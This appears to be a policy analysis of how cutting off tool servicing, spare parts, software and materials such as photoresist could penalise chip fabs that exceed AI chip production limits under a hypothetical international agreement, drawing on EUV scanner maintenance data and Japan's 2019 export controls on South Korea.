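# Cutting off tool servicing, spare parts and materials as a penalty for fabs that break AI chip production limits

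## What is a service cut-off, and when would it be used?

A service cut-off is a penalty in which suppliers withdraw some or all of their engineers, spare parts, software and materials from a chip factory, or fab. It would be used against a fab that exceeded the limit set by an international agreement on how many AI chips (the specialised processors that train and run AI systems) it may make. No such agreement is in force, so the penalty has to be judged from how fabs work and from what happened when governments restricted service and materials for other reasons.

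Limits target chips because outsiders can count them. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) argue that governments may want to halt or restrict dangerous AI development because advanced systems could escape human control, help attackers or set off conflicts between states. They see computing hardware as the main place to intervene. They cite 2025 forecasts that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, and the chips for that growth have to come from a few dozen advanced fabs. One of their plans is a moratorium, under which fabs would make no new AI chips.

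A production limit is the milder version. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty under which a council of governments could cap the total number of AI chips made each year. The cap would allow enough production to replace ageing chips and expand a little for approved uses, but not enough to build a stockpile, since a country with a large stockpile could quit the agreement and build a prohibited AI system before anyone else could react.

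An overrun is output above the limit. Suppose an agreement allows a fab 10,000 wafers of AI chips a month, each wafer yields fifty working chips, and the operator secretly runs 11,000 wafers. The fab then makes 50,000 extra chips a month. The draft treaty would monitor any cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent. By that standard, a ten per cent overrun at a single fab is a large violation.

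A government that wanted more than its share of AI chips would probably overproduce at a declared fab. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge that nobody can build a secret fab for the most advanced AI chips today, because such plants are too big and complex, and they expect this to hold for some years. A declared fab might not even have to start more wafers to exceed its limit. The same production lines also make other chips, such as smartphone processors, and the operator could move capacity from those to AI chips.

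Inspectors could catch a fab that exceeds its limit. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose using human inspectors, cameras, inventory audits and employee interviews to check that a fab has the capacity its owner claims and makes nothing unauthorised. But detecting an overrun doesn't stop it. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements or for ways to verify them. By their count, two include caps on chip production, three include fab inspections, and none has both. Their own analysis stops at detection, and they acknowledge leaving open what response should follow and what would make it a deterrent.

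There are other candidates for the response. The draft treaty relies on economic sanctions and visa bans, and in the last resort on disrupting the violator's AI development. Sanctions hit a whole economy and may take a long route to the fab. Shutting the fab would be more direct, and Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to verifying a shutdown from satellite images and electricity use. Someone still has to switch it off, though, and if the host government is behind the overrun, it won't. A service cut-off doesn't require anyone to enter the country. Most of a fab's suppliers are abroad, and they stop coming and stop shipping. (A fab in the United States or Japan would be a partial exception, since some of its most important suppliers are at home.)

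### How a fab makes a chip, and who supplies it

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a polished slice of nearly pure silicon. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) describes the cycle that follows. A deposition machine lays a thin film on the wafer, and another machine coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine, or scanner, then works like a projector. It shines light through a mask that carries the pattern for one layer, shrinks the image and prints it on the resist. It then moves the wafer slightly and prints the next copy. A developer washes away part of the resist, leaving a pattern of open channels, and an etching machine cuts that pattern into the film with gases or a chemical bath. For some layers, an implanter also fires ions into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Other machines measure the result and look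 for defects.

The wafer then goes through these steps again for the next layer. According to ASML's *How microchips are made*, a modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and making it involves hundreds of steps and can take up to four months. Each layer must line up with the one below with nanometre precision, an alignment engineers call overlay. At the end, a saw cuts the wafer into thousands of small chips or a few dozen large ones, and a packaging plant mounts them.

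Few companies supply each step:

| Step or input | What it does | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition | Lays thin films on the wafer | Applied Materials, Lam Research |
| Coating and developing | Applies the photoresist and washes it away | Tokyo Electron |
| Lithography | Prints the pattern | ASML |
| Etching | Cuts the pattern into the film | Lam Research, Applied Materials |
| Ion implantation | Tunes how the silicon conducts | Applied Materials |
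| Inspection and measurement | Finds defects and errors | KLA, Applied Materials, Lasertec (masks) |
| Photoresist | Takes up the printed pattern | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu Chemical |
| Mask blanks | Become the masks that carry the blueprint | Hoya, AGC |

*Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*, a TechInsights market ranking, puts ASML first, followed by Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA. The same five led in 2024. ASML is Dutch, Tokyo Electron is Japanese, and the other three are American. MarketsandMarkets, a market-research firm, lists deposition, etching, implantation, measurement and inspection among Applied Materials' products, the widest range of the five.

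How well a service cut-off works as a penalty depends more on whether the fab can replace the supplier than on the supplier's size. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) identifies several suppliers that a fab can't replace. ASML alone makes the most advanced scanners. Tokyo Electron has essentially the whole market for the coaters and developers that work alongside them, and Lasertec has a near-monopoly on the tools that inspect their masks at the same wavelength. Deposition and etching have more competing suppliers, but they compete to sell new machines. If Lam Research stopped servicing a fab's etchers, Applied Materials' etchers would be little help until the fab had bought some, installed them and tuned its process to them.

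### What suppliers can withhold

Suppliers can withhold four things, and each works on a fab differently.

Field service is the maintenance, calibration and repair that the toolmaker's own engineers do inside the fab. Gilli and colleagues report that ASML keeps roughly 10,000 customer-support engineers in its customers' fabs worldwide, working day and night in twelve-hour shifts.

Spare parts replace what wears out or breaks. ASML's most advanced scanner has over 100,000 components, or about 700,000 counting the parts inside its subsystems. They come from about 5,000 suppliers. ASML developed many of them jointly with the firms that make them, so a fab that has lost ASML's support can't count on buying replacements off the shelf.

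Software includes the updates that ASML supplies to keep a scanner running properly. A supplier can provide software without stocking parts or sending engineers abroad, and can cut it off by no longer sending updates.

Materials are what a fab uses up in normal running, such as photoresist and blank wafers. They come mostly from chemical and materials companies, and the main photoresist suppliers are Japanese. Withholding materials therefore needs the agreement of different companies and a different government than withholding ASML's engineers. Switching to a new photoresist is slow, because a fab has to test it with the scanner and every surrounding process before using it in volume.

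The effects also start at different times. Engineers can leave within days, but the fab can keep using the parts and chemicals in its storeroom until they run out. An operator who plans to exceed the production limit therefore has a strong reason to stock up first.

All four differ from the measure that governments have used most, a ban on selling new machines. Such a ban stops a fab from growing but does not affect the machines it already has. Suppliers report the two as separate businesses in their accounts. Service and upgrades for machines already in the field brought ASML €8.2 billion of its €32.7 billion in sales in 2025, about a quarter. Lam Research (2026) earned $2.47 billion of its $6.72 billion revenue for the second quarter of 2026, about 37 per cent, from customer support. That figure includes some new equipment of older types, so the share from service alone is smaller.

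A ban on new sales would leave China's existing chipmaking capacity in place. Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, estimate that Chinese companies bought close to 90 older-generation advanced scanners from ASML in 2024, and that these could support several million wafers a year of chips good enough for AI. The scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, often from ASML, so Fedasiuk and Torres want to restrict servicing as well as sales. They warn that with servicing, the fleet could run indefinitely. Their estimate also depends on servicing, because it uses a theoretical maximum of 2.4 million passes over a wafer per scanner per year, which is 275 wafers an hour with no stops for repairs.

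### EUV and immersion DUV

The two relevant generations of scanner are immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet) and EUV (extreme ultraviolet). Light with a shorter wavelength lets a scanner print finer patterns. Immersion DUV scanners use 193-nanometre light and put a layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. EUV scanners use 13.5-nanometre light, which they make by firing a laser at 50,000 droplets of tin a second. Almost every material absorbs this light, so the scanners steer it with mirrors instead of lenses. An EUV scanner costs between $150 million and $400 million. ASML makes all EUV scanners and about 90 per cent of the immersion DUV scanners delivered to customers.

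A fab can make fairly advanced chips without EUV by multi-patterning, which means printing the same layer several times with slightly different patterns. In 2022 SMIC, the leading Chinese chipmaker, sold seven-nanometre chips made this way. The technique is expensive because it adds lithography steps. A seven-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 of them, and a DUV fab has to do the dozen or so most demanding ones two or four times. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that a Chinese fab needs one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. For SMIC's next generation, five nanometres, they cite estimates that costs are 40 to 50 per cent above TSMC's and that as few as one chip in five is usable.

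The difference matters because the fabs that an agreement would most need to restrain are not the fabs that have lived through service restrictions. Scher and colleagues put TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips at around 90 per cent. Most AI chips come from its five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants can run, and they use EUV. The service restrictions on record fell on Chinese fabs. The Dutch government has barred EUV exports to China since 2019, so those fabs work with DUV alone. (In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML that it suspected one EUV machine had reached China. ASML denied it, and no supporting evidence is public.)

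Part of the Chinese experience applies directly to leading-edge fabs, because they use EUV scanners for the most critical layers and DUV scanners for the rest. If a TSMC plant lost support for its DUV scanners, it would face much the same problem as a Chinese plant. The best guess is that losing support for its EUV scanners would hurt more, because they are far more complicated and only one company makes them. However, a Chinese fab that prints a single layer in three or four passes has to line them all up, which pushes its scanners close to their limits. A small loss of accuracy may therefore hurt it more than a fab that prints the layer once. The complexity of EUV seems to matter more, so it is reasonable to treat the Chinese record as a cautious estimate of what an EUV fab would suffer, though nobody has tested this.

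### Speed, proportion and credibility

A penalty for overruns has to pass three tests.

The first is speed, the time between the cut-off and a real fall in output. In the example above, every month of delay gives the operator another 50,000 chips. If the fab could run normally for two years on its own staff's skills and stored supplies, it would make another 1.2 million chips, and the penalty would take effect too late to prevent the stockpile.

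A service cut-off is proportionate if suppliers can match the damage to the offence. A fab that went three per cent over its limit, perhaps through a counting error, should lose less than one that secretly doubled its output, and a fab that returns to compliance should be able to recover. Proportion is harder to achieve because only two or three plants make most of the world's AI chips. If the penalty can only stop a plant altogether, it would also deprive customers who broke no rule of permitted AI chips and, where the lines are shared, phone processors.

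Credibility depends on whether the suppliers and their governments would carry out a cut-off, and on whether the fab's operator believes they would before deciding to cheat. A cut-off would cost the suppliers money, since support is a large part of what they sell. This test also conflicts with the other two. Withdrawing everything at once is probably the quickest way to reduce output, but it is also the bluntest and the most expensive for those imposing it, and an operator who knows this may conclude that the threat is empty.

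## What do the maker's engineers, parts and software do for a scanner?

A cut-off can only work quickly if the fab's machines need their makers often. EUV scanners do, because some of their parts wear out in normal use and they drift out of adjustment as they print. Immersion DUV scanners need much less attention.

### The EUV light source

Most of the known wear happens where the machine makes its light. *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography* (Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) describes how this part works. A droplet generator melts tin and pushes it through a nozzle, and the jet breaks up into droplets about 30 micrometres wide. An infrared laser hits each droplet twice, first with a weak pulse that spreads the tin out and then with a strong one that turns it into a plasma hot enough to give off EUV light. A curved mirror called the collector gathers the light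 and sends it to the rest of the scanner.

The droplet generator is one of the shortest-lived major parts. According to WikiChip Fuse's *SEMICON West 2019* (2019), a report on an ASML talk, its running life rose from around 100 hours in 2014 to more than 1,000 in July 2019. Fomenkov's *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM* (2019) gave a lower average that November of over 700 hours in customers' fabs. At that rate, a fab replaces the generator about once a month. Older models also had to power down for a tin refill, but the NXE:3400C, which ASML introduced in 2019, can be refilled while running. A first-hand account of that model on EUV Litho called the generator a major source of downtime. If the generator fails and the fab has no replacement, the scanner has no light and stops.

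The collector fails more gently. It is 65 centimetres across, carries a coating of many thin layers, and faces upwards in a vessel full of tin debris. Hydrogen flowing through the vessel slows the fast tin ions and carries off heat. It also reacts with tin on the mirror to form a gas, stannane, which pumps then remove. But some of the stannane breaks down before it gets out and puts tin back on the surface, so the cleaning is never complete and the mirror slowly dims. Fomenkov's slides show how far ASML had reduced the problem by 2019:

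| Scanner model | EUV light power | Reflectivity lost per billion pulses | Time to swap the collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3300B | 80 watts | 0.6% | 120 hours |
| NXE:3350B | 125 watts | 0.4% | 50 hours |
| NXE:3400B | 250 watts | 0.15% | 28 hours |

ASML aimed for a collector swap in under eight hours on the NXE:3400C. It redesigned the vessel with a door for the collector, because engineers had to take apart a large part of earlier scanners to reach it.

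By 2021 the mirrors lasted longer still. *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*, Chen's summary of a conference talk, reports that they lost ten per cent of their reflectivity after 200 billion pulses. At 50,000 pulses a second, that is 46 days of continuous firing. The source fires only while it is exposing a pattern, which Fomenkov and colleagues assume to be about 60 per cent of the time, so a mirror would take around eleven weeks of production to lose that much. Developers originally hoped that the most critical parts of the source would last 30,000 hours, or more than three years.

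A scanner with a dim collector can still give the photoresist the fixed dose of light it needs by moving the wafer more slowly and exposing each spot for longer. As one participant pointed out in the discussion of Chen's summary, this works until the fab can no longer accept the lower output. A ten per cent loss of light reduces output by slightly less than ten per cent, because loading wafers and moving between exposures take as long as before. Collectors dim even in a well-supported fab, so it runs a little below the advertised speed. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023) gives ASML's target for the NXE:3800E as at least 220 wafers an hour with a clean collector.

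The drive laser, which fires at the tin, is more dependable. It is a carbon dioxide laser of more than 20 kilowatts that usually sits on the floor below the scanner. TRUMPF, the German company that builds it, says the laser is available more than 99 per cent of the time and that most of its service work is preventive. If the laser weakens, the scanner gets less light and slows down, and if it fails, the scanner stops. TRUMPF trains ASML's staff to do more than 95 per cent of the service on their own. If ASML withdrew, the laser would therefore lose most of its support too, provided TRUMPF also refused to step in.

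Vacuum pumps keep air out of the light's path and remove used hydrogen. Edwards, which supplies vacuum and hydrogen-handling systems for EUV, monitors them continuously because hydrogen is flammable. If the gas flow weakens, more tin reaches the collector mirror. Fomenkov and colleagues warn that tin building up inside the vessel can block the light or the exhaust, or drip onto the mirror, so someone has to open the vessel and clean it.

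Most of these interval figures are at least five years old, and ASML has changed the source since. Hummler, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *High-power EUV light sources (>500w) for high throughput* that the NXE:3800E has more than 500 watts of EUV power, with an improved droplet generator, laser and collector. Parts may last longer now, but the new source also fires more often, so a collector rated for a given number of pulses would reach that number in fewer days. It seems safest to assume that the source still needs major parts every few weeks to every few months.

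### Mirrors and stages

After the collector, the light bounces off a series of mirrors in the scanner itself. Fomenkov and colleagues give an example with ten reflections, in which each mirror reflects at most 67 per cent of the light, so about two per cent reaches the wafer. If every mirror lost one per cent of its reflectivity, the wafer would get nearly ten per cent less light.

These mirrors sit further from the tin, but they still deteriorate. van Kampen (2016) lists contamination and oxidation among the effects of EUV radiation on them, and according to an older article in Semiconductor Digest, engineers eventually have to take the system apart and recoat or replace the optics. There seems to be no public figure for how often this happens. The interval is probably years, but a fab could hardly do the work itself. The mirrors come from Zeiss, and Gilli and colleagues compare their precision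 to a surface the size of Germany with no bump higher than a tenth of a millimetre.

The stages carry the wafer and the mask at very high acceleration and must stop within about a nanometre of the right place. Their clamps must stay flat and their temperature stable. If either changes, the scanner prints the pattern in the wrong place. The moving parts appear to wear slowly. Maas and colleagues report that ASML ran the upper module of the NXE:3800E through more than 50 million test cycles at its new, higher acceleration without a problem.

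Dirt is a more frequent problem. A particle on the mask prints the same flaw in every copy of the pattern. In 2019, about one particle landed on the front of the mask for every 10,000 wafers exposed, which takes less than three days of uninterrupted work at 155 wafers an hour. Fabs can cover the mask with a thin membrane called a pellicle, but the membrane absorbs some of the light, which reduces output.

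### How much of the time the machines run

All this maintenance affects availability, the share of time in which a machine is fit for production. According to WikiChip Fuse, availability in 2019 was around 70 per cent for the worst fifth of EUV scanners and close to 85 per cent for the best fifth, while DUV scanners were already at 95 per cent. By mid-2021 the range for EUV was 75 to 95 per cent. Availability is also rising for ASML's newest generation, called high-NA because its optics collect light over a wider angle. The high-NA fleet reached 84 per cent in July 2026, and ASML is aiming for 90 per cent in the fourth quarter, according to *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* (van Gerven, 2026). At 84 per cent, a machine is out of action for about 27 hours a week, even with the maker's full support.

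On the figures from 2019 and 2021, a plant with twenty EUV scanners would replace a droplet generator every day and a half to two days. It would also replace a collector about every four days if it swapped each one after a ten per cent loss. Work this frequent is why the engineers are in the building rather than on call. How far output would fall without them depends on the fab's own staff and its stock of parts.

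### Immersion DUV scanners

A DUV scanner gets its light from high-voltage discharges that produce flashes in a chamber of gas containing argon and fluorine, so it has no molten tin or mirror facing a plasma. The discharges slowly erode the electrodes and foul the gas, so the fab has to refresh the gas regularly and eventually replace the chamber. As the chamber ages, its light becomes weaker or less steady, and if it fails, the scanner stops working.

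Bubbles and particles in the immersion water cause defects in the printed pattern, so the parts that supply and contain the water need cleaning and occasional replacement. The lens can last for many years, though deposits and long exposure to the light gradually affect how well it transmits that light. The stages need the same kind of maintenance as those in an EUV machine.

*Lithography*, a 2024 article by Lithos Graphien, an anonymous author with decades in the industry, claims that ASML's immersion scanners can often run for months without maintenance and much longer before they need a spare part. This is one insider's judgement, not a measurement, but it fits the six-month service interval that Fedasiuk and Torres give. Older machines can be very durable. ASML claims in *Refurbished systems* that almost every lithography system it has ever sold is still in use. However, those systems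 had ASML's support throughout, and Lithos Graphien expects a scanner without spare parts to become useless eventually.

### Why a running machine can print scrap

Keeping a scanner switched on is easier than keeping it accurate enough to put each layer in the right place. ASML specifies that, in its acceptance test, layers must line up to within 1.1 nanometres on the NXE:3600D, an EUV model from 2021, and within 0.9 nanometres on the NXE:3800E.

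At that scale, even slight warming or vibration matters. A 300-millimetre silicon wafer expands by almost 0.8 nanometres when it warms by a thousandth of a degree. The mirrors absorb some of the light that hits them, so they heat up and change shape during a day's work. The mask and its clamp also warm up. Gilli and colleagues note that even vibrations from passing traffic can push an EUV scanner out of tolerance unless the machine compensates for them.

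The scanner corrects much of this by itself. Before exposing a wafer, it measures marks on the layers already there and works out how the wafer has shifted or stretched. A sensor in the wafer stage checks the image for distortions. The machine then adjusts its optics and stages for each wafer, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D*.

A slower correction loop runs through the whole fab. After a scanner prints a layer, a measuring tool checks how far the new pattern is offset from the earlier one, and the fab uses the result to correct later exposures. Hardwareluxx's *Warum ein ASML-Serviceverbot China helfen könnte* ("why an ASML service ban could help China") points out that the fab also has to match its scanners to one another, since different machines may print different layers of the same chip. Layers printed on one scanner can line up well with each other but badly with layers printed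 on another.

These loops can only correct errors that the sensors can detect and the machine has room to adjust. A worn clamp or contaminated sensor may cause errors beyond those limits, and then an engineer has to find the cause, replace or realign parts, and recalibrate the machine. Until then, the scanner may keep running at full speed while it prints connections that miss the wires below them. The light dose can go wrong in the same way, and for the finest features an error of more than a few per cent ruins the pattern.

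If the fab catches the error right away, it can strip off the photoresist and print the layer again. It can also take more measurements per wafer to improve the alignment. Both remedies use scanner time. If nobody catches the error, it may only show up when the fab tests the finished chips, weeks or months later. A loss of calibration can therefore reduce the number of working chips without reducing the number of wafers processed, so judging a cut-off by wafer counts alone would underestimate its effect.

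### The service organisation

ASML has roughly 10,000 support staff, more than a fifth of its workforce of just over 44,000. Not all of them repair scanners, because ASML's *Customer support* includes in that group applications specialists, who tune the machines to a customer's process.

A new ASML engineer trains for close to a year, at centres in Taiwan, the United States and Germany, before working on a machine unsupervised. Much of what they learn isn't in a manual. Gilli and colleagues describe an engineer who noticed by touch that a cooling hose was slightly warped. If the hose had burst, the machine would have stopped at once. A fab's own technicians may pick up some of this skill by working alongside ASML's engineers, and ASML also runs courses for customers' staff in the Netherlands and Taiwan.

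ASML stores spare parts close to its customers and fulfils more than 99 per cent of requests within 24 hours, so in normal times a fab has little reason to hold a large stock of its own. This makes a sudden cut-off more effective, but it also leaves ASML's stock near the fab, quite possibly in the same country. A host government that supported the fab in breaking the production limits might seize those parts unless ASML moved them first.

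Many used parts go back to ASML for repair. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 gives a reuse rate of 90 per cent for parts returned from customers and the company's own factory. According to ASML, it had local repair centres in the Netherlands, the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and China by 2023, but its aim for 2025 was to repair in the customers' own regions only ten per cent of the parts that needed service. After a cut-off, a fab would lose these repairs as well as deliveries of new parts.

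Engineers also work from data collected by ASML's software, which tracks how machines perform and flags those that fall short. Its diagnostics are meant to predict failures so that the fab can schedule repairs between production runs. This matters because a customer may lose thousands of euros for every minute a machine is down. A fab under a cut-off would have to spot problems itself, and ASML would probably no longer be able to see how the machines were performing.

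Customers pay heavily for this support. TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026) reports that ASML earned €2.762 billion from its installed machines in the second quarter of 2026, about 30 per cent of its €9.326 billion total revenue. That figure includes upgrades as well as service (ASML, 2026), so it overstates what fabs pay just to keep their machines running. This revenue grows as more machines enter use, which Dassen gives as a main reason for its rise in 2025 (*Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen*).

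### What the supplier can do through software

The mildest step is to withhold software updates. A scanner would keep running on the software it already has, but the fab would miss later bug fixes and better corrections, and it might have trouble when it changed its process or fitted a newer part. On its own, this would be a weak penalty for a fab that only wanted to keep making the same chip.

A supplier could also send an update that makes the machine worse. Lithos Graphien proposed this in 2024 as a way for ASML to keep serving Chinese customers under export controls that ban scanners based on their overlay. Many improvements in overlay came from software, for instance through better correction algorithms or extra measurements. ASML could remove some of these improvements, leaving a scanner with an overlay of 2.5 nanometres, and restore them if the rules changed. The machine would be no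 slower but less suited to advanced chips.

Slowing a scanner would suit a production limit better than making it less accurate, because it would reduce output without increasing the number of defective chips. ASML already sells upgrades that raise the speed of installed scanners, and heise online's *Lithography systems* reports that demand for them is strong. Some of these upgrades probably involve new hardware, so a supplier may not be able to reverse them remotely. If it could, slowing scanners would be a natural choice for a mild, reversible penalty.

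Throttling is still a proposal, and it isn't clear that ASML has ever reduced the performance of a customer's machine as a sanction. A reader of Lithos Graphien's article doubted that the effect would last, arguing that Chinese engineers could restore the lost performance even if the software were well protected. The objection is reasonable for a large state-backed fab with time to experiment. But undoing a software lock is risky on a machine that needs sub-nanometre corrections, because a mistake could reduce output more than the throttle did.

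The most drastic option is to switch the scanner off. In May 2024, press reports based on unnamed sources claimed that ASML could remotely disable its EUV scanners in Taiwan if China invaded. This capability is unconfirmed, though a company that writes a scanner's software could plausibly build it in. The reports did not establish how a command would reach the scanner, whether it would cause damage, or how long a skilled operator would need to undo the shutdown.

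A remote command also works only if the scanner is connected, so an operator who expected such a command could disconnect the scanner from outside networks and refuse new software before exceeding the production limit. A supplier could get around this by designing software that stops the scanner unless it receives fresh authorisation every few weeks. There is no good evidence that ASML's scanners work like this today, and chipmakers would have reason to resist it, since a mistake or a hacker could then stop a compliant fab. For now it would be unwise to count on remote control as more than an addition to withdrawing people and parts.

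### Etching, deposition and inspection tools

The other toolmakers also keep engineers at their customers' fabs. Etching and deposition machines treat wafers in chambers of reactive gas, often a plasma, which eats away at the chamber's inner parts and leaves residue on its walls. Fabs have to clean the chambers and replace those parts regularly, or particles fall on the wafers and the machine etches or coats them unevenly. According to TrendForce, these machines also need calibration, software updates and component repairs. A fab usually has many such chambers, so losing one hurts less than losing a scanner, but a shortage of parts would affect all chambers of the same type. If inspection and measuring tools fail, wafers can keep moving, but the fab loses the measurements it needs to correct its scanners and may not notice that it is making scrap. Service is a big business for these toolmakers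 too. Tokyo Electron's Field Solutions division, which sells parts, maintenance and modifications, brought in ¥626 billion in the year to March 2026, 16.3 per cent more than the year before.

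## Which materials could be withheld, and how long would stocks last?

A fab with well-maintained machines still stops if it runs out of chemicals. Photoresist would probably be the hardest to replace. Few companies make the grades that advanced chips need, it degrades in storage, and each customer uses a version tuned to its own process.

### Photoresist

Most resist for advanced chips is a mixture of a polymer, a solvent and a compound that releases acid. *Trends in High-End Photoresists* (Murashige, 2023) explains that EUV light knocks electrons out of the polymer, and these make the compound release its acid. The acid breaks the polymer's bonds, so the developer can wash the exposed areas away. A good resist prints fine detail, leaves smooth edges and needs little light, but improving one of these properties tends to worsen another.

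The best compromise in a resist depends on the chip and the fab's machines. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's *Integrated Report 2024* (2025) describes resists as custom-made products that the company adjusts repeatedly to suit each customer's process. A fab that lost its supplier would have to repeat these adjustments with a new one. It would also have to check that the new resist doesn't give off molecules that contaminate the scanner's optics, a risk that Gilli and colleagues mention.

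There seems to be no public figure for how long this takes. A reasonable guess is several months for a resist that already works in another fab, and years for one that a company still has to develop. The chairman of Xuzhou B&C Chemical, one of China's main resist makers, said in 2026 that the company aimed to mass-produce several resists for advanced chips within five years, according to 自由財經's *反制中國稀土武器 日本有王牌？* (2026), a Taiwanese news article on Japan's leverage over China.

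Three Japanese companies, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR and Shin-Etsu Chemical, hold about 90 per cent of the market for EUV resist, Digital Today reports. Resist for immersion DUV, called ArF resist after the argon fluoride in the laser, comes from a wider group. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's latest integrated report, *統合レポート 2026* (2026), puts the company's share at 29.3 per cent for EUV resist, where it ranks first, but 14.4 per cent for ArF resist, where it ranks fourth. Most of the other large makers are Japanese too, so the Japanese government could stop most of the supply. This would also cost the companies little, since the world market for chip resist was worth about $3.1 billion in 2025, roughly a third of what ASML alone earned from service and upgrades.

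There are a few alternatives outside Japan. Dongjin Semichem in South Korea is developing EUV resist, and Lam Research has a dry version that a machine deposits as a vapour instead of spreading as a liquid. But a fab would need different equipment for dry resist, and Lam would probably take part in the cut-off. Inpria, an American firm that makes another new type of resist, has belonged to Japan's JSR since 2021.

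Resist ages because its ingredients slowly react with one another and can form particles. TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* (2025), citing Taiwan's Commercial Times, gives high-end resist a shelf life of three to six months. That may be a little short. MicroChemicals, a distributor, lists six to nine months for the shortest-lived resists from the German maker Merck, though these are older types than EUV resist. MicroChemicals guarantees that at least three months of shelf life remain on delivery.

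Materials can sometimes be used after the date on the bottle. Kayaku Advanced Materials' *Shelf Life Policy* notes that one of its suppliers can extend the life of some products. A desperate fab could also test its expired materials and use those that still worked, though it would probably get more defects.

Even so, shelf life limits how much an operator can gain by hoarding. If resist keeps for six months from delivery, the fab's newest bottles expire six months after the last delivery, however many it has bought. The fab in the earlier example, which makes 50,000 extra chips a month, could make at most 300,000 more extra chips before it had to use expired resist. If the last bottles arrived with only three months left, it could make at most 150,000. Fabs don't usually disclose how much resist they hold, but they probably stock well below this maximum, because hoarded resist may expire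 unused.

There is one report of a resist shortage reducing a fab's output. According to TrendForce, a temporary pause in Shin-Etsu's deliveries in 2021 cut SMIC's efficiency by about 20 per cent. The claim is second-hand and does not define "efficiency", so it deserves little weight.

### The other materials

Withholding the other materials would be a weaker penalty, for reasons that vary by material. The storage times below are approximate because they depend on the grade and the container.

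| Material | Function | Main makers | How long it keeps | How hard it is to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask blanks | Plates that become masks | Hoya, AGC | Probably a year or more | Very hard for EUV, with two or three makers |
| Hydrogen fluoride | Etches and cleans wafers | Japanese firms, with rivals in South Korea, Taiwan and China | Probably a year or more | Moderately hard, because of the purity needed |
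| Speciality gases | Feed lasers, lay down and etch films | Varies by gas | Years for inert gases such as neon | Easier for simple gases, harder for ultrapure compounds |
| Polishing slurry | Flattens the wafer between layers | Entegris, Resonac, Fujimi | Often six months to a year | The fab must test it for each polishing step |
| Blank wafers | The base of every chip | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO, GlobalWafers, Siltronic, SK Siltron | A year or more in sealed boxes | Easier, with five large makers |

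Mask blanks come from even fewer companies than resist. But a fab needs blanks only to make new masks, and it already has the masks for any chip it is producing. It would need replacements if those masks wore out or became too dirty to clean. Withholding blanks would therefore mostly delay new designs.

Slurry is a liquid full of fine abrasive particles, which can clump over time and scratch the wafer. Slurry therefore has some of the same advantages as resist, but more firms make it and it doesn't have to match the scanner. A fab that ran out of wafers would stop completely, but wafers store well, so an operator could build up a large reserve before exceeding its limit.

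### Japan's controls on South Korea

The best-documented case of a government restricting chip materials began on 1 July 2019, when Japan's trade ministry announced tighter controls on exports of three materials to South Korea, effective 4 July (EY, 2019). The controls covered photoresist, hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimide, a heat-resistant plastic for displays. Japan's official reason was that South Korea had not done enough to prevent the resale of sensitive goods. The two governments were also in dispute over compensation for Koreans' forced labour during the Second World War.

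South Korea looked very exposed. Between January and May 2019 it got 92 per cent of its imported photoresist from Japan, 94 per cent of its fluorinated polyimide and 44 per cent of its hydrogen fluoride, according to industry figures in The Daily Star's *The high-tech trade dispute rooted in Japan’s wartime history*. All three together cost it only $144 million.

Japan restricted these exports without banning them. Exporters had been able to use one bulk licence for many shipments, but now had to apply separately for each contract and give details of the product and its end user. For resist, the stricter rules covered only the EUV kind. Approvals came slowly at first. Eight weeks after the controls began, Kim (2019) reported the first approved shipment of hydrogen fluoride in *Japan OKs 1st shipment of hydrogen fluoride to S. Korea*. Japan had allowed two resist shipments by then.

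Japan exported 479 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea in July, 83.7 per cent less than in June, according to finance ministry figures in The Japan Times (2019). Makioka and Zhang (2023), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, followed the trade until May 2021. To separate the effect of the controls from general swings in trade, they compared changes in Japan's exports of the restricted materials to South Korea with changes in its exports of other products and to other countries.

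For hydrogen fluoride, they found that the value of Japan's exports to South Korea fell 87.9 per cent below what it otherwise would have been (the natural logarithm of the value fell by 2.111, and e^−2.111 is about 0.121). The quantity fell by 97.5 per cent.

These two figures imply that the average price per kilogram rose almost fivefold, possibly because shipments of cheap, less pure acid stopped while Japan still licensed some of the purest grades. The customs code covers every grade, and South Korea paid Japan less than $2 a kilogram on average in 2018, so much of the trade was probably in ordinary acid. Fabs may therefore have lost less of what they needed than the fall in tonnage suggests.

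Makioka and Zhang found no fall in exports of resist or fluorinated polyimide. Here too the customs codes cover much more than the restricted products, so a drop in EUV resist could be hidden in the total. South Korea's resist imports from Japan jumped in July 2019, probably because buyers were stockpiling, then dipped for several months before recovering.

South Korean firms also found other suppliers. Samsung began buying resist in Belgium from a joint venture between JSR and the research institute imec. Makioka and Zhang estimate that South Korea's imports from Belgium under the customs codes for resist and polyimide rose to more than five times what they would otherwise have been. So at least some of the replacement resist came from a plant that a Japanese company co-owned but Japan's export licences did not cover. To close that route, a cut-off would have to bind resist makers wherever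 their plants are.

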